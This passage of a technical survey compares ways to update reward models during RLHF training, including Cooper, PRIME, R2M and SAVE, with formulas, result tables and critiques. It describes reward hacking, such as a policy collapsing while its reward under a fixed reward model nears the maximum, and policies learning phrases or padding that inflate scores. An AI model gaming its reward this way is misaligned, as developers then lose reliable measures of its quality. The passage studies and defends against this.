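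4. The policy writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts and learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, without any labels.

The policy's update changes the log probability of an answer in proportion to

p − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer it to the other answer in the pair, and ε is a small positive constant. Each pair counts in both orders. If p is 0.7 for the better answer and ε is 0.05 (an invented value), the better answer gets a push of 0.25 and the worse one −0.15. A further term holds the policy close to a running average of its own earlier weights.

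Without ε, the policy improved at first and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could prevent this by lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint, but both gave worse results than adding ε. They call the constant an affirmative nudge and offer no theory of why it works. One possible reason is that the two pushes in a pair otherwise cancel exactly, while an answer's log probability can fall without limit. Training could then shift probability from both answers to text the policy has never sampled. The nudge favours text that the policy has sampled and the reward model has scored.

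### Choosing which answers to compare

For information-directed exploration, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each paired with a fixed random network that helps keep their predictions different where there are few labels. This adds less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters. For all 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers, each of the 100 small networks predicts how likely people are to prefer the first answer. The labeller sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

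If half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is wrong. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero, and a label would add little because the networks already agree, even if people are evenly split on that pair. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

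Here, disagreement among reward models only determines which examples to label, whereas ensemble penalties use it to lower the reward. The 2017 experiments had tried choosing examples this way with three reward models and found little benefit.

Information-directed exploration matched the offline procedure's performance with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. The periodic procedure refreshes its reward model every 25,600 comparisons, so it would not yet have refreshed it by that point. Part of the tenfold saving comes from how the policies were trained. The offline policy learned from random pairs of its own answers, while the online policies learned mostly from the best and worst of 16 answers, which gives a stronger signal from the same reward model.

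The simulated labeller, a Gemini-based reward model, also judged the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its faults would have won more comparisons. It also returns labels immediately. If people labelled the 313 batches needed for 20,000 labels and took five minutes per batch, training would pause for a total of 26 hours.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold saving. This comes from fitting each procedure's win rate with

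win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If it were 1.9 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold. The offline curve would also have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the researchers tested.

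### Answers that a program can check

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labeller with a program that checks answers to maths problems against known solutions. Such a program can supply the reward by itself, but it often rejects correct answers in unusual formats. In one test, 96 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of the correct answers. Cooper therefore uses the program only to find reliable training examples. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scores the policy's answers, using the question and the known solution as additional input.

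At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a problem and learns from their scores with GRPO. Cooper then picks one answer that the program accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong result. If the program still accepts the rewritten answer, the assistant tries again. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the correct answer as preferred. If Cooper can't build a valid pair, it skips the problem in this update. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's average for one fixed reward model run (38.9) doesn't match that run's scores.

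| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 while its average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Yet updating barely changed the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of judging maths answers. That accuracy was 89.4 per cent before reinforcement learning and stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout the updates, so the benchmark did not detect the weakness that ruined the run with the fixed model.

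How Cooper builds its pairs may explain the protection. The rewritten answer probably keeps much of the policy's wording, so if the policy has learned a phrase that raises its score, the phrase will often appear in both answers. The reward model then can't use the phrase to tell the answers apart and has to rely on the mathematics.

The updated reward model beat the checking program by only about half a point, which could be chance. Cooper is therefore stronger evidence for the need to update a learned reward than for the need to use one in maths training.

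PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and others introduced in 2025, also updates its reward model using checked answers, but it scores the steps within an answer too. Its reward model is a language model, and its score for an answer is

r = β × Σ log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π_φ is the probability that the reward model gives to each token, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The loss is −log σ(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a wrong one. Each token's share of the sum then serves as its own reward, so nobody has to label individual steps and the reward model can keep learning from the policy's latest answers.

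Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the loss constrains only the total of the step scores. Two steps that score 1 and 1 have the same loss as two that score 5 and −3, so a single step's score may mean little. They instead train the model to predict from every partial answer whether the finished one will be correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for locating mistakes from 25.4 to 39.1. The correct prediction for a partial answer depends on how well the current policy would finish it, so this kind of reward model goes out of date as the policy improves, even if every label is right.

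### Using the policy's hidden states

Most requests to a chat model have no answer key. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without collecting any labels during training. Their method, R2M, gives it an additional input: the policy's own last-layer hidden states for the answer. A small attention module condenses these into one vector, and R2M mixes it with the reward model's hidden state before computing the score:

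mixture = ω × reward model's state + (1 − ω) × condensed policy states.

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy, so the reward model's own state always has the larger weight. With a minimum of 0.6, ω stops falling after 44 per cent of the run.

After each policy update, R2M takes the group of answers to each prompt and treats the one with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. It trains only the attention module and the output layer, with the loss

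0.7 × Bradley–Terry loss + 0.3 × entropy of the group's scores.

R2M calculates the entropy by standardising the scores and turning them into probabilities with the softmax function. Huang and colleagues added this term because the policy's answers become more alike late in training and their scores bunch together. They say it widens the gaps between scores, but standardising removes the overall scale, so doubling every gap leaves the entropy unchanged. The entropy is 1.75 for eight answers split evenly between two scores and 1.06 for one answer scored above seven equal ones, so training instead favours scores in which one answer stands out.

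The researchers tested chat policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare their answers with a reference model's and adjusts the win rate for length. With GRPO, R2M raised the win rate from 29.5 to 35.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and from 22.7 to 25.8 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The ablations used the Llama policy with RLOO.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate |
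|---|---|
| Fixed, without policy states | 28.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% |
| R2M without the Bradley–Terry loss | 31.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of policy states | 25.4% |
| R2M with its new parts left untrained | 24.4% |

The policy's hidden states can therefore provide useful information about an answer that the reward model had missed, though not what a person would think of it. Huang and colleagues also found that the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3 per cent to between 77 and 79 per cent.

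### Comparing each answer with an expected score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, argue that pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers can create false preferences. In their example, a prompt asks for the topic of a passage, and the policy gives two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which the reward model scores 7.47 and 7.72. Training the reward model on them as a pair would widen this gap, even though it doesn't reflect a difference in quality.

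Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of the policy's answers. Call this prediction V. SAVE treats answers that score above V as good and those below it as bad, and skips a prompt if all its answers fall on the same side. The loss is the sum of two terms:

good answers: −average of log(e^r / (e^V + sum of e^r over the good answers))

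bad answers: −log(e^V / (e^V + sum of e^r over the bad answers)).

If V is 1, and one good answer scores 2 and one bad answer scores 0, each term is 0.31. This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a gap of 1, with V in place of the other answer's score. A separate squared-error loss keeps V close to the current group's average score.

In the example, V was 5.4, so both answers counted as good and SAVE did not compare them with each other. SAVE also ignores answers close to V. At first, an answer must score at least 1.1 points above or below V to count, but this threshold falls to zero halfway through the run.

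From then on, SAVE could label some answers bad even when all 16 answers to a prompt were equally good, which is the mistake it was meant to avoid. This happens if V is accurate, because V then lies in the middle of the answers' scores. A baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that such labels can harm the reward model. It replaced V with the group's actual average, which always has some answers on each side unless every score is equal, and the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 76.0 to about 69 per cent.

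SAVE raised the average to 76.7 per cent with a Qwen2.5 policy and 77.3 per cent with a stronger Qwen3 policy, compared with 76.4 per cent from further training on existing preference data. With the Qwen3 policy, removing the threshold lowered the average to 76.6 per cent, and freezing the policy lowered it to 76.5 per cent. However, accuracy on the PPE Preference benchmark fell from 68.4 to 67.5 per cent with the Qwen2.5 policy.

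The researchers also compared the policies on AlpacaEval 2, using a newer reference model and a smaller reward model than Huang and colleagues used.

| Training | Win rate, Qwen2.5 3B | Win rate, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| PRIME | 12.2% | 43.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| GRPO with R2M | 17.5% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with SAVE | 17.9% | 53.3% |
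| GRPO, new policy trained against SAVE's finished reward model | 20.2% | 54.2% |

R2M's advantage over a fixed reward model was about 1 point or less here, compared with 3 to 6 points in its original tests. SAVE's advantage was between 1 and 2 points. These are differences in win rate after correcting for length. Without the correction, the Qwen2.5 policy trained with SAVE had a win rate of 21.6 per cent, lower than the 24.4 per cent for the one trained with plain GRPO. Training with PRIME gave worse results than no training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of answers that a program can check.

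The last row of the table has the best result for both policies. Wang and colleagues updated the reward model alongside one policy and then used it to train another from the start. Wolf and colleagues had also found that restarting the policy after each round worked best. So even if updating the reward model at every step improves it, the policy trained alongside it may not be the best one to keep.

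### Whether self-labelling reinforces errors

Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer at 1.0 and a plain one at 0.5, but people prefer the plain one. With a human label, the loss would be 0.97, and training would narrow the gap and eventually reverse it. If the reward model labels the pair itself, it marks the padded answer as preferred, and the loss is 0.47. Training reduces this loss by widening the gap, which makes the error worse.

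Self-labelling can still help when errors are random. If the model scores most complete answers above incomplete ones but misjudges a few because of odd wording, training on many of its own labels can strengthen the general pattern and correct the exceptions. A preference for padding across all topics would be part of the general pattern, so self-labelling could strengthen it too.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, improving the policy also leads it to produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. They assume, among other things, that policy training increases the reward model's average squared error. The policy would then be good at finding the reward model's mistakes, but someone would still have to supply the correct labels. The feedback-loop argument about retraining is stronger here because no outside judgement enters the loop.

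Updating the reward model sometimes made results worse. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation task, a version that updated only the output layer on its own labels, without the policy's hidden states, lowered the win rate from 75.2 to 67.0 per cent with GRPO and from 75.3 to 66.9 with RLOO. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers left average benchmark accuracy at 76.0 per cent, but lowered it from 69.2 to 67.7 on JudgeBench, which tests judgements of complex answers. Ackermann and colleagues found that an earlier method, which retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's answers, did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons.

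R2M and SAVE improved their policies, so self-labelling isn't always harmful. But both studies used AI models to judge those policies, and these judges may share some of the reward model's preferences, such as favouring a particular format. Neither study had people compare the trained policies.

### Reweighting the old labels

The off-policy correction of Ackermann and colleagues, described in the previous section, retrains the reward model on existing human labels and can't produce new ones. It multiplies each pair's loss by w^η, where w is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the SFT model, and η limits extreme weights. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, because the new reward model should be most accurate near it.

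A gold reward model judged the summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, two corrections raised the average win rate over three seeds from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, they raised the win rate from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

The ablation raises doubts about how much of the gain comes from the corrections. On one seed, PPO won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, PPO with the moving KL reference won 67.5 per cent, and the method with one correction won 68.6 per cent. The moving reference therefore accounts for most of the one-correction method's gain over PPO. A second correction raised the rate to 71.7 per cent.

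The weights were also almost equal. With η set to 0.001, a pair that had become 300 million times as likely would count only 1.02 times as much as an unchanged one, and a pair that had become 10^43 times less likely would still count 0.9 times as much. The published ablations don't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights. Retraining may have helped simply because the new model had different accidental errors, which the policy had not yet learned to exploit.

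The benefit of the moving reference seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that policies got worse when each round continued from the last. But Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05, which gave their policies a much stronger incentive to stay near each new reference.

Retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples gave better results than retraining it every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suspect that PPO's value function, which they reset each time, needed time to become accurate again. GRPO and RLOO don't use a value function, so they avoid this delay.

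### Compared with retraining in rounds

| Method | New information about quality | When the reward model changes | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining in rounds | Human labels | Between policy runs | Another policy run for each round |
| Information-directed exploration | Preference labels, simulated so far | Every 64 comparisons | Labels in real time |
| Cooper | Checked answers | Every step | An assistant model to rewrite answers |
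| R2M | None | Every step | Training a small part of the reward model |
| SAVE | None | Every step | 12% more time and 24% more memory |
| Off-policy correction | None | Every 100,000 samples | Retraining on the old pairs |

In a run with the Qwen3 policy, SAVE took 29 hours instead of 26 and used 62 gigabytes of memory on a GPU instead of 50. Another round of ordinary retraining usually needs a whole new policy run, but SAVE's best policies also needed a second run.

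Retraining in rounds is easier to control, because the developer can test each new reward model before using it. Updating at every step removes the pause for testing, so a bad update changes the rewards for the next batch of answers, which then supply the data for the next update. Updating at every step also makes it harder to keep using old labels, because the reward model in Asghari and colleagues' online procedure learns from each comparison only once. None of these studies used real human labels to compare updating at every step with retraining in rounds.

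For a chat model, it is safer to collect labels in rounds and use disagreement among several small output heads to choose which answers people compare. This keeps the most promising part of Asghari and colleagues' method without requiring labels in real time, although nobody has measured how much of the reduction in labels would remain. Updating the reward model at every step is easier to justify where a program can check answers reliably.

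### Monitoring a reward whose scale moves

When the reward model changes during training, average reward may rise because the answers improve, because the scores shift, or both. Huang and colleagues present R2M's higher reward curve as a sign of more effective training, but R2M's reward model had been learning to give higher scores to the answers it already preferred, so the curve can't be compared directly with a fixed reward model's.

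A developer can separate the two effects by saving copies of both models and their answers to a fixed set of prompts. Suppose these are the average scores before and after 100 steps:

| | Answers from step 0 | Answers from step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from step 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Reward model from step 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The training log would show the reward rising from 1.0 to 2.1. But the answers improved by 0.4 when scored with the old reward model, and by only 0.1 when scored with the new one. Most of the rise comes from the change in the reward model. The two models' scores may also differ in spread, so the developer should divide each improvement by the standard deviation of that model's scores on the step 0 answers.

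Changes in the spread of scores also affect the KL penalty. If every gap doubles while β stays the same, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. This matters for PPO and RLOO, but not for GRPO, which normalises the scores. Asghari and colleagues' method uses a predicted probability, which limits the size of each push, but larger gaps still bring the push closer to its maximum.

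The developer still needs held-out human comparisons of recent answers, both with each other and with SFT answers, because none of these measurements can show whether the reward model is right. With 500 comparisons and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a fall of 5 points would be a good reason to pause training. After such a fall, the developer should restore the policy and the reward model from the same step, because an older reward model may misjudge a newer policy's answers.
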